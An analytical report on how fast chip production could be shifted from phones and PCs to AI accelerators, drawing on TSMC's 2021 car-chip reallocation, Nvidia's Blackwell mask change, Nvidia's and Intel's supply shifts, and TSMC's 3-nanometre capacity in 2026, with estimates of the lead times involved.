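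A government could go further than TSMC did in 2021 by letting unfinished phone wafers wait indefinitely. The first accelerator wafers would then face very short queues. If waiting makes up at least half of a normal cycle, many might be finished after about eight weeks instead of 16. Queues would build up again as accelerators filled the line, so this too would mostly be a one-off gain in time. It would strand up to 608,000 wafers, worth about $12 billion at the $20,000 per N3 wafer that SemiAnalysis reported in 2021. No foundry is known to have tried this on a leading-edge line, and wafers left too long between certain steps can spoil.

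### Differences from a switch to accelerators

Most car MCUs came from older nodes, with fewer layers and shorter cycle times. If the reported cycle time of 40–50 days for car chips is right, wafers started in late January 2021 could have left the fab by mid-March even without priority. The same change on N3 would not have raised output until May. The quick rise in MCU output is therefore a poor guide to how soon a leading-edge line could deliver.

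The MCUs were also established products, like the AMD and MediaTek chips that helped refill N7 in 2020, so no one had to wait for a new design. They use simple packages with no HBM, so a finished wafer was much closer to a usable product.

TSMC acted under political pressure, but it chose which customers would wait and for how long. Wei said the company had "worked dynamically with other customers" to free the capacity. He declined to discuss business terms on the same call, so it isn't clear what those customers received in return.

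The amount of capacity was small as well. Even if all of TSMC's car revenue in the second quarter of 2021 had come from MCUs, a 30% increase in their output would have been worth only about 1% of the company's total revenue. The share of wafers was probably somewhat higher, since wafers on older nodes are cheaper. Smartphones still brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Diverting all of the smartphone capacity would displace more than twenty times as much business, as a share of revenue, as the extra car chips did.

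## Nvidia's Blackwell mask change in 2024: design, mask and qualification times

The chips that gained capacity in 2020 and 2021 had finished designs, but a party diverting wafers to accelerators might not have a finished design for the production line where slots came free. Nvidia's experience with Blackwell, its generation of data-centre GPUs after Hopper, gives an idea of how long even a small part of preparing a chip for production takes. In 2024 Nvidia had to change the masks of a finished Blackwell design after production had started.

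### From samples to volume shipments

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Blackwell would start shipping in the second fiscal quarter (ending 28 July 2024), ramp up in the third (ending 27 October 2024) and reach data centres in the fourth (ending 26 January 2025), Quartz reported.

Blackwell shipped only as samples in the second quarter. In Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 28 August, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" and would begin the production ramp in the fourth quarter. On that day's call, published as Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Huang said the mask change was complete and that the fourth quarter was when products would ship, not when production would start.

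By the next call, on 20 November, Blackwell was in full production. According to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), the company had shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the third quarter but no commercial Blackwell products. It expected to ship billions of dollars' worth in the fourth quarter, more than it had forecast in August. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* put the first server deliveries in about the first week of December.

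The ramp therefore slipped by one fiscal quarter. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* summarises the August press reports of a delay of three months or more, which agree with this.

### Which layers changed

A chip's transistors are in its lowest layers, and the metal wiring that connects them is in the layers above. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, divides late corrections into base-layer changes, which alter both the transistors and the wiring, and metal-only changes, which alter only the wiring.

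Nvidia didn't say which masks it had changed. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported a rumoured redesign of the top few wiring layers and of the bumps, the tiny contacts that connect the die to its package. TrendForce cited a Taiwanese press report that the metal layers had been unstable, but that Nvidia had solved the problem by July and did not need a new tape-out. Huang's statement that "there were no functional changes necessary", quoted by Quartz, is also consistent with a change to the metal layers alone. That is the most likely explanation, although it depends on unnamed sources.

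Changing the masks was probably only part of the repair. Each Blackwell GPU joins two large dies through small silicon bridges in the package. Patel and colleagues reported that the bridges also needed a redesign, and that the package could warp because its materials expand by different amounts when heated.

A metal-only change saves time in two ways. It usually needs two to four new masks, compared with about 100 for a complete redo, according to Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*, a guide on a personal technical site. The foundry can hold back some wafers once their transistors are finished and add the corrected wiring later. A reader commenting on SemiAnalysis describes this practice and adds that a base-layer change at an advanced node costs nearly as much as a full mask set, because the fine lower wiring usually has to change too.

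### How long the correction took

Nvidia hasn't said when it found the fault. If it didn't yet know about it when Huang gave the original schedule in late May, the redesign and new masks took at most 14 weeks, counting to the announcement on 28 August. On the same assumption, the whole repair took at most about six and a half months, counting to the first server deliveries.

The servers with corrected chips shipped 14 weeks after the August announcement, or 18 weeks after the end of July, when the problem was solved according to TrendForce. An N5 wafer takes about 13 weeks to make, so only one to five weeks remained for packaging, testing and assembly. Epoch AI usually allows about eight weeks from packaging to shipment. Nvidia may have met this schedule by using wafers held back before the wiring stage, asking for priority processing (hot lots), or starting corrected wafers before the end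 of July.

Packaging also contributed to the delay. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC had too little capacity for the new type of packaging and was still converting older lines to it. Even with perfect masks, Nvidia might have shipped fewer GPUs than it had planned.

Starting production early cost Nvidia money. Its gross margin fell by 3.3 percentage points in the second quarter, mainly because of write-downs on low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products. That drop equals about $1 billion on revenue of $30 billion, so the write-downs alone probably cost less. A government in a hurry would surely accept a loss of that size.

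While Nvidia was fixing the Blackwell die, it sold more of its older Hopper GPUs, whose proven die was available in volume. The H200, which pairs the existing Hopper die with newer memory, began its ramp in the second quarter. In the third quarter, its sales exceeded $10 billion, which Kress called the fastest product ramp in the company's history.

### Design and tape-out

A mask change comes at the end of a much longer process. Architects first decide how many calculating units the chip will have and how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the circuit, lay it out and check that signals arrive on time. For a new leading-edge accelerator, getting from first plans to tape-out probably takes two to three years. Nvidia releases a new generation every year only because its teams work on several at once.

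Simpler chips can take much less time to develop. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, but on an old 28-nanometre process. AMD's MI455X is much more complex, with 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, which puts the cost of designing a large new chip at hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI tools have sped up parts of this work. Wang lists claims from the main design-software companies, including a report by Synopsys of up to a 50-fold speed-up in producing checked circuit descriptions for selected tasks. None of these claims measures the time to deliver a whole chip. Suppose the accelerated task takes up 20% of an 18-month project. A 50-fold speed-up would then shorten the project to

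18 × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 14.5 months

Wang gives two reasons why the rest is harder to shorten. A one-line change to a widely connected signal can alter the layout across much of the chip, so engineers have to repeat many checks. AI agents can also produce more variants than the checking software and its users can handle. But newer benchmarks, such as CLOSER-Bench, already test agents on tasks that run from specification to layout. If agents become good at the whole sequence, design times could fall a lot within a few years.

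### Making the masks

A design for TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs about 81 masks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. A full set for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars.

Software first adjusts the pattern on each mask, because light blurs fine shapes on the way to the wafer. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software, which runs these calculations on GPUs, could cut the computing time for one mask from two weeks to one night. This is a vendor's claim about computing time only, and the speedup comes mostly from faster hardware rather than AI.

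An electron-beam machine then writes the pattern. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum thread *Durations of process steps* says this takes half a day per mask. At that rate, 81 masks would occupy one machine for about six weeks, or five machines for about eight days. Inspection and repair add time, but the fab uses the masks in sequence, so it can start wafers before the last ones arrive. A fair estimate is three to six weeks for a full set and one to two weeks for a few wiring layers. Another contributor says that rushing samples adds less than 20% to the mask costs of a 5-nanometre chip.

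Even an accelerator already in production might need more copies of its masks, since each mask can be in only one lithography machine at a time. If a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, one mask can serve about 58,000 wafers a month. Filling TSMC's N3 lines, at about 165,000 wafers a month, with a single accelerator design would take about three copies of every mask. The foundry could make the extra copies while it processed the first wafers.

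### First silicon and yield

The first wafers of a new design go to engineers, who look for faults that simulation missed. SemiAnalysis notes that the first version rarely goes into production and that each new mask set adds months.

Yields keep improving long after sales begin. Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4* quotes Kress as saying in November that the mask change had improved Blackwell's yields. Production was already at full scale by then.

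An emergency producer would have little reason to wait for a good yield. If only 30% of the dies work, it can start production and switch to corrected masks when they are ready. This wastes wafers, but it has plenty of them. Faults that appear only after packaging are more serious because they also waste HBM.

### Reliability tests and what a producer could skip

A chip that works on its first day may still fail after a few months. Qualification tests check for such weaknesses by putting sample chips under stress. The best known is the high-temperature operating life test. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, normally requires 77 chips from each of three production lots to run without a failure for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C or more and at full voltage.

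Heat speeds up many kinds of wear, by a factor that engineers usually estimate as

exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

where T₁ is the normal operating temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy needed to set off the wear, often taken as 0.7 electronvolts. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of use. For one that runs at 85 °C, as a hard-working accelerator might, the factor is only about 10, and the test represents about 13 months. Extra voltage during the test adds to both figures.

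Cutting the test to one week would save five weeks, but a week of testing at 85 °C represents only about ten weeks of use. A flaw that appears after four months of use could therefore go unnoticed and ruin a large part of the stock at once. A producer could reduce that risk by shipping after a week and continuing the test, which would give it at least some warning.

Other tests expose samples to humidity, or repeatedly heat and cool them over hundreds of cycles. An operator with air-conditioned data centres could probably skip the humidity test. The heating and cooling cycles matter more, especially for a new package, because they reveal the kinds of cracks and broken contacts that warping can cause. Any producer would still have to test each die and package electrically, because it has no other way to tell which ones work.

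Data-centre operators can tolerate some failures. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia recommends keeping at least one four-GPU tray, about 6% of the GPUs, in reserve in each 72-GPU rack. A party that needed its accelerators for only a few months might accept a much higher failure rate than a company selling them with a warranty.

### Four starting points

How soon an accelerator reaches volume production depends mainly on how much of the design, mask and qualification work is already done. The estimates below run from the decision to the first volume wafers leaving the fab, and exclude the packaging, testing and assembly that follow. They assume a cycle time of three to four months and, if a new mask set is needed, four to six weeks to make it and match it to the machines.

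| Starting point | Redesign | Total time to first volume wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Already in production on that line | None | 3–4 months |
| Same design, moved to a sister fab | None | 4–11 months |
| Design moved to a variant of the same node | 3–6 months | 7–17 months |
| Design moved to another node or foundry | 9–18 months | 17–29 months |

For a sister fab or a node variant, the lower figure assumes that the foundry accepts the risk of starting volume production at once. The higher figure includes a round of test wafers and six weeks of testing first. Both figures for another node or foundry include test wafers, because a new layout is unlikely to work well enough the first time. Running those test wafers as hot lots could save up to two months. The redesign times are rough estimates because foundries and designers seldom publish them.

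A sister fab (another plant that runs the same process) can use the same layout but not necessarily the same masks. *Embracing Chaos* describes fabs that try a mask on several EUV machines and then use it only on the one that gives the best results. A second plant has to repeat this matching with its own machines. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that production of Blackwell chips had started at TSMC's Arizona fab, and in October it and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. The six months between the two events fall within the range in the table, although neither company was in an emergency.

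The amount of redesign needed to move a chip between variants of a node varies. TSMC kept N4's design rules compatible with N5's, so a chip can move between them with modest changes. Its second 3-nanometre process, N3E, has different design rules from the first, so moving a chip between those two is closer to moving it to a new node.

A chip moved to another foundry needs a new layout, even if the two foundries' nodes have the same name. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes that "2 nm" processes from TSMC, Samsung and Intel can each have a different combination of transistor and wire spacing. A company that wants a choice of foundries has to pay for two versions of its chip, as Tesla has done.

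### How a long production cap would change the starting point

Phone makers are usually the first to use a new node. Nvidia's first accelerators in the N5 family, the Hopper GPUs, came out in 2022, two years after the family's first phone processors. The gap has since narrowed, and AMD's MI455X already uses 2-nanometre dies.

A strict cap could widen the gap again. Designers would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an accelerator they could sell only in small numbers, while phone and PC chips would keep moving to newer nodes. After five or ten years, there might be no accelerator design for the best consumer lines. A party that wanted to divert those lines would then need 17–29 months instead of three or four.

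The foundry could still avoid this by using its older lines. If it kept the design files, it could make new masks for an old accelerator and restart production in roughly the time a sister fab needs. The chips would be weaker, and there would be fewer of them if the foundry had meanwhile converted some of those lines to newer nodes.

The effect also depends on whether the cap limits the number of accelerators or their total computing power. If it limits the number, designers have a strong reason to make each one as powerful as possible, on the newest node available. The cap would then preserve the fastest starting point. Only a limit close to zero, or a ban on new designs, would be likely to remove it.

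Even then, a party could prepare a design in secret. The work needs engineers, computers and the foundry's design rules, none of which is easy to spot from outside, and AI tools may reduce the number of people who have to know. A finished but untested layout would still need masks, test wafers and probably a correction, so volume wafers would be about 8–11 months away. If the party had also tested the chip and stored the masks, the wait would be no longer than for an accelerator already in production. The few dozen wafers needed for testing would be hard to notice in a fab that starts thousands a day.

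A designer could also adapt a permitted product into an accelerator. A gaming GPU, for example, has many of the same calculating units, so the designer would mainly have to change the memory connections and the package. Companies already reuse dies this way. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia planned to use one smaller Blackwell die, the B102, both in a GPU for the Chinese market and in a substitute for the delayed B200.

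Inspectors would be most likely to catch such preparations at the mask shop. A secret accelerator needs its own set of about 80 masks, and very few companies can make them for a leading-edge node. Inspectors would miss a chip disguised as a permitted product unless they could also examine its layout.

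## Nvidia and Intel shifting their own supply towards data-centre chips

When TSMC made room for car chips in 2021, other customers had to wait. A company that moves its own supply from one product to another doesn't make other customers wait. Nvidia can reassign the wafer starts, packaging and memory it has already booked, and Intel can reassign whole production lines because it owns its fabs. Both companies moved supply towards data-centre chips in late 2025 and early 2026. Neither had to negotiate with a displaced customer, so the delays they met had other causes.

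### Nvidia's H200: started, stopped and restarted

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200, a Hopper GPU, to approved customers in China. Nvidia already had about 700,000 of them in stock, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. In January Jensen Huang said that new H200s were "flowing through the line", and by early March Nvidia's suppliers had made about 250,000.

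On 5 March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Large sales were still waiting for approval in Washington and Beijing. On 17 March, Huang said that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers and was "restarting our manufacturing", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

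Most of the first 250,000 chips probably came from dies that Nvidia had in storage, or from wafers that TSMC had started before Trump's announcement. IFP dates the chips' production to the roughly nine weeks between early January and early March. An N5 wafer spends about 13 weeks in the fab, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives estimates of about ten and 16 weeks for the time between a finished wafer and a sale. Even with the shorter estimate, a wafer started on the day of the announcement would not have become an H200 ready for sale until May.

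A stockpile of unpackaged dies could seriously weaken a production cap. Inspectors who counted only finished accelerators would miss the stockpile, and its owner could turn the dies into accelerators in about two months if enough memory and packaging were available.

Later sales are a poor measure of how fast the restarted production was, because delivery dates depended on politics and hardly at all on factory time. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products there in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). By then, about 600,000 finished H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

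### What Nvidia could have redirected

"Capacity at TSMC" could mean wafer production or packaging, since TSMC does both. Wafer starts that the H200 gave up could have gone to Blackwell almost at once, because both chips use the N5 family of processes. IFP notes that TSMC can switch a line between variants of that family by adjusting settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main machines. Rubin dies use N3, so TSMC would have had to refit the H200's line to make them.

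Rubin could not use the H200's memory either. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM3e, which Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPU also uses, but Rubin needs the newer HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both generations on the same process, so they could switch future wafers to HBM4. But HBM4 takes more than six months from wafer to finished stack, according to Nenni's forum post *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 production, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, which reproduces a news article on the halt. A switch made in March would therefore have yielded no extra HBM4 stacks before September.

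Packaging capacity is therefore the most likely thing to have moved. Both products need CoWoS, and Nvidia had reportedly booked more than half of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS output. They use different versions of it, so TSMC may still have had to adjust some lines. Rubin dies were available to package. TrendForce relays a report that TSMC began volume production of them early in 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) announced on 16 March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production. More packaging capacity could have brought some Rubin shipments forward by a few weeks.

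IFP calls the reported move "direct evidence" that the inputs used for H200s would otherwise have gone to American customers. That is too strong, because the report is unconfirmed and doesn't specify which inputs moved. IFP's broader argument, that the two products compete for scarce capacity, doesn't depend on the report.

The quantities also suggest that logic wafers mattered least. If each wafer yields about 50 usable dies, which is plausible for such a large die, 250,000 H200s need 5,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 576,000 N5-family wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so the H200s used less than 1% of a quarter's output.

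The memory they used was a much bigger loss. IFP calculates that, if the supply of HBM3e can't grow, making 100,000 H200s uses the memory for 75,000 B200s. On that basis, the 250,000 H200s used the memory for nearly 190,000 B200s, which together would have had 1.7 times the H200s' processing performance. This is an upper limit, since suppliers can usually find some extra memory, but it suggests that anyone short of HBM should choose the accelerator that gets the most computing power from each stack, even if an older one would be quicker to restart.

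### Gaming GPUs: fewer chips, but because of memory

Nvidia's recent gaming GPUs use the same 4-nanometre process family as its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. Nvidia could therefore switch wafers from gaming to data-centre GPUs without any refit or the agreement of other TSMC customers. If wafers were the main shortage, gaming GPUs would probably be the first source of diverted wafers.

Gaming production seems to have fallen. IFP cites reports that Nvidia was expected to cut output of some gaming GPUs by as much as 30–40%, and that it had cancelled all new gaming releases for 2026. That would be the first year without one in nearly three decades. The reported reason for both was a memory shortage. The makers of HBM also supply the graphics memory for gaming GPUs, and they were short of capacity for every type of memory.

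When Nvidia cuts gaming GPU production to save memory, it also frees wafer slots. IFP cites industry sources who expected TSMC's N5 and N3 lines to be fully booked through at least the first half of 2026, so someone almost certainly used those slots, and Nvidia had a strong incentive to fill them with Blackwell dies. Neither company has said that this happened. It is also hard to infer a wafer shift from which models Nvidia cut, because the gaming GPUs with the largest dies tend to have the most memory. Nvidia may plausibly have moved wafers to data-centre chips, but the public evidence supports only a shift of memory.

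### Intel's switch from PC to server processors

Intel is a better case for measuring delays because its executives told investors when they had moved wafers. It makes PC and server processors, partly on the same nodes, and in the second half of 2025 it ran short of both types. The shortage was worst on two older processes, Intel 10 and Intel 7, where it had no plans to add capacity. CRN's *How Intel Got Caught Off Guard By A CPU Shortage Again* lists a PC family and a server family, both from 2023, among the scarce products. AI data centres need large numbers of server processors to coordinate the work of their accelerators, which are separate chips.

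On 23 October 2025 Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said the company would "prioritize wafer capacity for server shipments over entry-level client parts", meaning cheap PC processors, according to Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He expected the shortage to be at its worst in the first quarter of 2026. On 22 January 2026 he said this was because Intel had begun shifting wafers towards servers in the third quarter of 2025, but those wafers would "not come out of fab until late Q1'26", according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026).

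If "late Q1" means March, the delay was between 22 weeks (from the end of September to the start of March) and 39 weeks (from the end of June to the end of March). Both are longer than the 14–20 weeks that the SIA gives as the usual cycle time for advanced processes.

Some of the difference may be real factory time. Intel 7 doesn't use EUV machines, so its finest layers need extra patterning steps, and wafers queue for longer in a full fab. A gradual switch would also lengthen the gap between the dates. If Intel changed only a few wafer starts in September and most of them in late October, a typical server wafer that left the fab in mid-March would have spent about 20 weeks there. The dates therefore fit a switch limited only by cycle time, but rule out a faster one.

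Intel had also lost time before it moved any wafers. On the *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, Zinsner said every big cloud customer had expected, about six months earlier, to buy processors with more cores, but not a larger number of them. Intel had planned its production accordingly. A government preparing a breakout would know in advance what it wanted to make, so it could avoid this part of the delay.

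### How much of Intel's growth came from diversion

Intel's sales moved strongly towards servers over the following year:

| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | PC revenue | Data-centre share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $4.1 billion | $8.5 billion | 33% |
| Q4 2025 | $4.7 billion | $8.2 billion | 36% |
| Q1 2026 | $5.1 billion | $7.7 billion | 40% |
| Q2 2026 | $6.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 41% |
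| Q3 2026 | $7.3 billion | $8.1 billion | 47% |

Intel's data-centre revenue rose by 15% in the fourth quarter of 2025, months before the extra server wafers left the fab. Intel covered the gap by selling inventory, and by January its finished goods were down to about 40% of their peak. Dating the switch from sales figures would therefore put it far too early.

In the first quarter of 2026, Intel's data-centre revenue rose 7% and its PC revenue fell 6%, but the shift in supply does not fully explain these changes. In the April edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), CFO David Zinsner also credited better yields, shorter cycle times, higher prices and the sale of inventory that Intel had written down. The server wafers that came out in March still needed packaging and testing, so most of their chips probably reached customers in the second quarter.

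Data-centre revenue then jumped by 24%, while PC revenue rose by 15%. PC revenue should have fallen if diversion had been the main cause. The July edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) says that the factories had started more wafers and improved yields on all three main nodes. Output of 18A, Intel's newest process, grew by more than half in one quarter. Diversion probably accounts for some of the jump in server sales, but growth in total output was at least as important.

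Intel's PC revenue fell 5% year on year in the third quarter (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*). By then Intel had less need to turn PC makers away, because the memory shortage was reducing demand for PCs (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). Even so, a year after announcing the shift, Intel could not make enough server processors, which left its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "disappointed" (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). A factory disruption also threatened near-term supply (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel's server surge faces a supply setback as PC weakness persists*).

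Intel limited the harm to its PC business by buying more PC wafers from other foundries while it kept its own for servers. These purchases added to the demand on those foundries, so the world's supply of data-centre chips grew by less than Intel's did. A government that diverted all the leading-edge lines within its reach would find it harder than Intel did to have the displaced phone and PC chips made elsewhere.

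### What a single owner still has to wait for

Nvidia and Intel were shifting their own supply, so neither had to persuade a rival chip designer to give up wafer slots, compensate it or get out of a supply contract with it. According to IFP, Nvidia can move identical inputs, such as HBM3e stacks, between its own products without asking anyone, but if it needs a different type of memory or wafer, its suppliers have to change production plans that they usually fix well in advance. Intel has more freedom over wafers because it owns the fabs as well as the designs.

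Both companies still had to consider their customers. Zinsner said Intel "can't completely vacate the client market", and Intel cut back on the cheapest PC processors first. A PC maker that received no chips might have switched to AMD permanently. A government could ignore that risk for a few months, and so divert a larger share of the wafers than Intel was willing to.

Owning the supply did not shorten manufacturing time. According to the article that Nenni reproduces, Nvidia could need up to three months to resume H200 production if export rules eased. That is close to the cycle time of an N5 wafer, although the article doesn't make clear whether the three months end with the first new wafers or the first finished chips. The only quick gains came from Nvidia's stored dies or half-finished wafers and Intel's stocks of finished processors.

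Intel was also short of substrates, the small boards on which finished dies sit, and its customers were short of memory. Tan told investors that large computer makers and cloud companies could usually get memory, while smaller firms had to "scramble" for it. Intel therefore tried to send its scarce processors to customers that already had memory, since processors sent to anyone else would have sat in a warehouse.

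## TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026: from phones to accelerators

In 2026, accelerator designers took over much of the capacity on TSMC's N3 lines, which had mostly made phone and PC chips. This moved wafer starts between companies, whereas Nvidia and Intel moved supply between their own products. It is the largest shift from consumer chips to AI chips so far, and it was still under way in late 2026.

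### From spare capacity to shortage

N3 began earning revenue in 2023. In SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. The next version, N3E, needs far fewer EUV layers, costs less and has attracted more customers. Apple uses N3 for recent iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for flagship phone chips, and Intel for some PC processors. In late 2025, heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* still gave Apple and MediaTek as its examples of N3 customers.

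CNAS puts N3 utilisation at about 70% in early 2025. Nvidia could not use the spare capacity for Blackwell, because Blackwell is an N5-family design. By late 2025 the N3 lines were running near or above 100% of their planned capacity, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance.

Demand then rose sharply because several companies' new accelerators used the same node. Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350X were already in production on N3 in 2025. In 2026 Nvidia began moving from Blackwell to Rubin, and Amazon started N3 wafers for its Trainium3 early in the year to produce large volumes in the second half. AMD's next-generation MI400 series uses N2 for its computing dies but N3 for the supporting dies.

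An AI server needs N3 wafers for chips other than its accelerators. Nvidia makes Rubin's companion processor, Vera, on N3, along with the switch chips that connect the GPUs. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) also mentions the base dies at the bottom of HBM stacks. A party that diverted wafers only to accelerators could therefore run short of the chips that link them.

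TSMC could not respond by quickly building new fabs. C.C. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, almost three years after the AI boom began. N3 supply in 2026 therefore depended largely on decisions TSMC had made before it knew how many accelerators its customers would want.

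### SemiAnalysis's forecast and TSMC's results

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI products would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their category includes server processors and networking chips, so the share for accelerators alone is lower. They expected phone and PC processors to take most of the rest in 2026, and forecast 437,000 wafer starts for phones that year. All these figures come from a supply-chain model, and the phone figure was based on orders that phone-chip companies placed when they still expected phone sales to grow slightly.

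TSMC does not publish each customer's share of a node, so its results allow only an indirect test of the forecast. The table gives TSMC's total revenue and the share of wafer revenue from each node. The 2025 figures come from TSMC (2025) and TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). The latest figures come from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call on 15 October 2026.

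| Quarter | Total revenue | N2 | N3 | N5 family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 0% | 23% | 37% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 0% | 25% | 36% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 8% | 33% | 28% |

If wafers make up a steady share of TSMC's revenue, N3 revenue doubled in a year and rose by about 72%, or roughly $6 billion, between the first and third quarters of 2026. TSMC's revenue from phone chips on all nodes grew by only about $0.5 billion over the same period, from $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, networking chips and PC and server processors, grew by about $10 billion. Nearly all the growth on N3 must therefore have come from products other than phone chips, as the forecast implied.

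The results don't show whether the AI share of N3 was 50%, 60% or 70%. Revenue is also a poor measure of wafer volume when prices are rising, and TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026.

The forecast for 2027 is less certain. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to leave N3 for N2, but N2 is also short of capacity. Phone-chip companies might keep using both nodes through 2027, Liu reported in September (*2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, 2026). If they do, consumer chips could still take up more than 14% of N3 capacity.

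TSMC has also found more supply than it expected in the spring. In April it forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by more than 30%, and by October it had raised this to about 44%. Demand grew too. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in October Wei called the gap between supply and demand still large and could not say whether it would widen or narrow.

### How much came from phones

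Accelerators could gain a larger share of N3 in three ways. TSMC could add capacity and use it for accelerators, phone makers could need fewer N3 wafers, or TSMC could refuse phone makers wafers they still wanted. Only the second and third would free existing capacity, and the third is the only one that resembles what a government would do in a breakout.

Added capacity is the easiest to estimate. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese reports that N3 capacity was 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 180,000 by the end of 2026. TechNode's figure for the second quarter is 160,000–175,000. In August the investment firm Wedbush estimated that TSMC would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of schedule, according to 钛媒体's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片*.

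These reports are roughly consistent with TSMC's revenue. Wafers sold in the first quarter entered the fab in late 2025, and those sold in the third quarter entered it in the spring. If we take the middle of each range, capacity grew by 34% between those dates. With a 15% price rise, revenue would have grown by 54%, less than the actual 72%. If capacity instead grew from the low end of the first range (120,000) to the high end of the second (175,000), revenue would have grown by 68%. Higher utilisation or more expensive versions of N3 could account for the rest.

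If capacity rose steadily between the reported dates, TSMC had room for about 1.9 million N3 wafer starts in 2026, an average of 160,000 a month. The 437,000 phone wafers in the SemiAnalysis model would be about 23% of the year's total. AI products, at just under 60% of the total, would use about 96,000 wafers a month, leaving about 64,000 for consumer and other chips.

How much of the AI growth came from capacity taken from consumer chips depends on those chips' share of capacity at the end of 2025, which no company has published. The next table uses two plausible values for that share and a starting capacity of 125,000 wafers a month.

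| | Consumer and other chips at 60% of N3 in late 2025 | Consumer and other chips at 75% of N3 in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wafer starts per month, late 2025 | 50,000 | 31,000 |
| AI wafer starts per month, 2026 average | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Increase | 46,000 | 65,000 |
| Part matched by added capacity | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Part matched by fewer consumer and other chips | 11,000 | 30,000 |

On these assumptions, added capacity accounts for between half and three-quarters of the increase, so TSMC may have met most of the new accelerator demand by expanding, even in the year of the N3 shortage.

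The remaining 11,000–30,000 wafers a month moved away from consumer chips for a mix of reasons, of which weak phone sales explain a small part at most. CNAS cites analysts who expected the phone market to shrink by 13% in 2026, and cutting the 437,000 phone wafers by that much would free fewer than 5,000 a month. The actual figure is probably lower, because phone chips made on N3 are mostly for expensive models, and Wei said in April that high-end phones were selling better than the rest.

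The move to N2 was probably much larger. TSMC was starting about 50,000–60,000 N2 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, by Wedbush's estimate. It supplied them to both phone and AI customers. That volume is easily enough to absorb all the consumer wafers that N3 lost. TSMC's phone revenue also rose 10% in the third quarter as N2 sales climbed, although autumn phone launches usually lift sales in that quarter.

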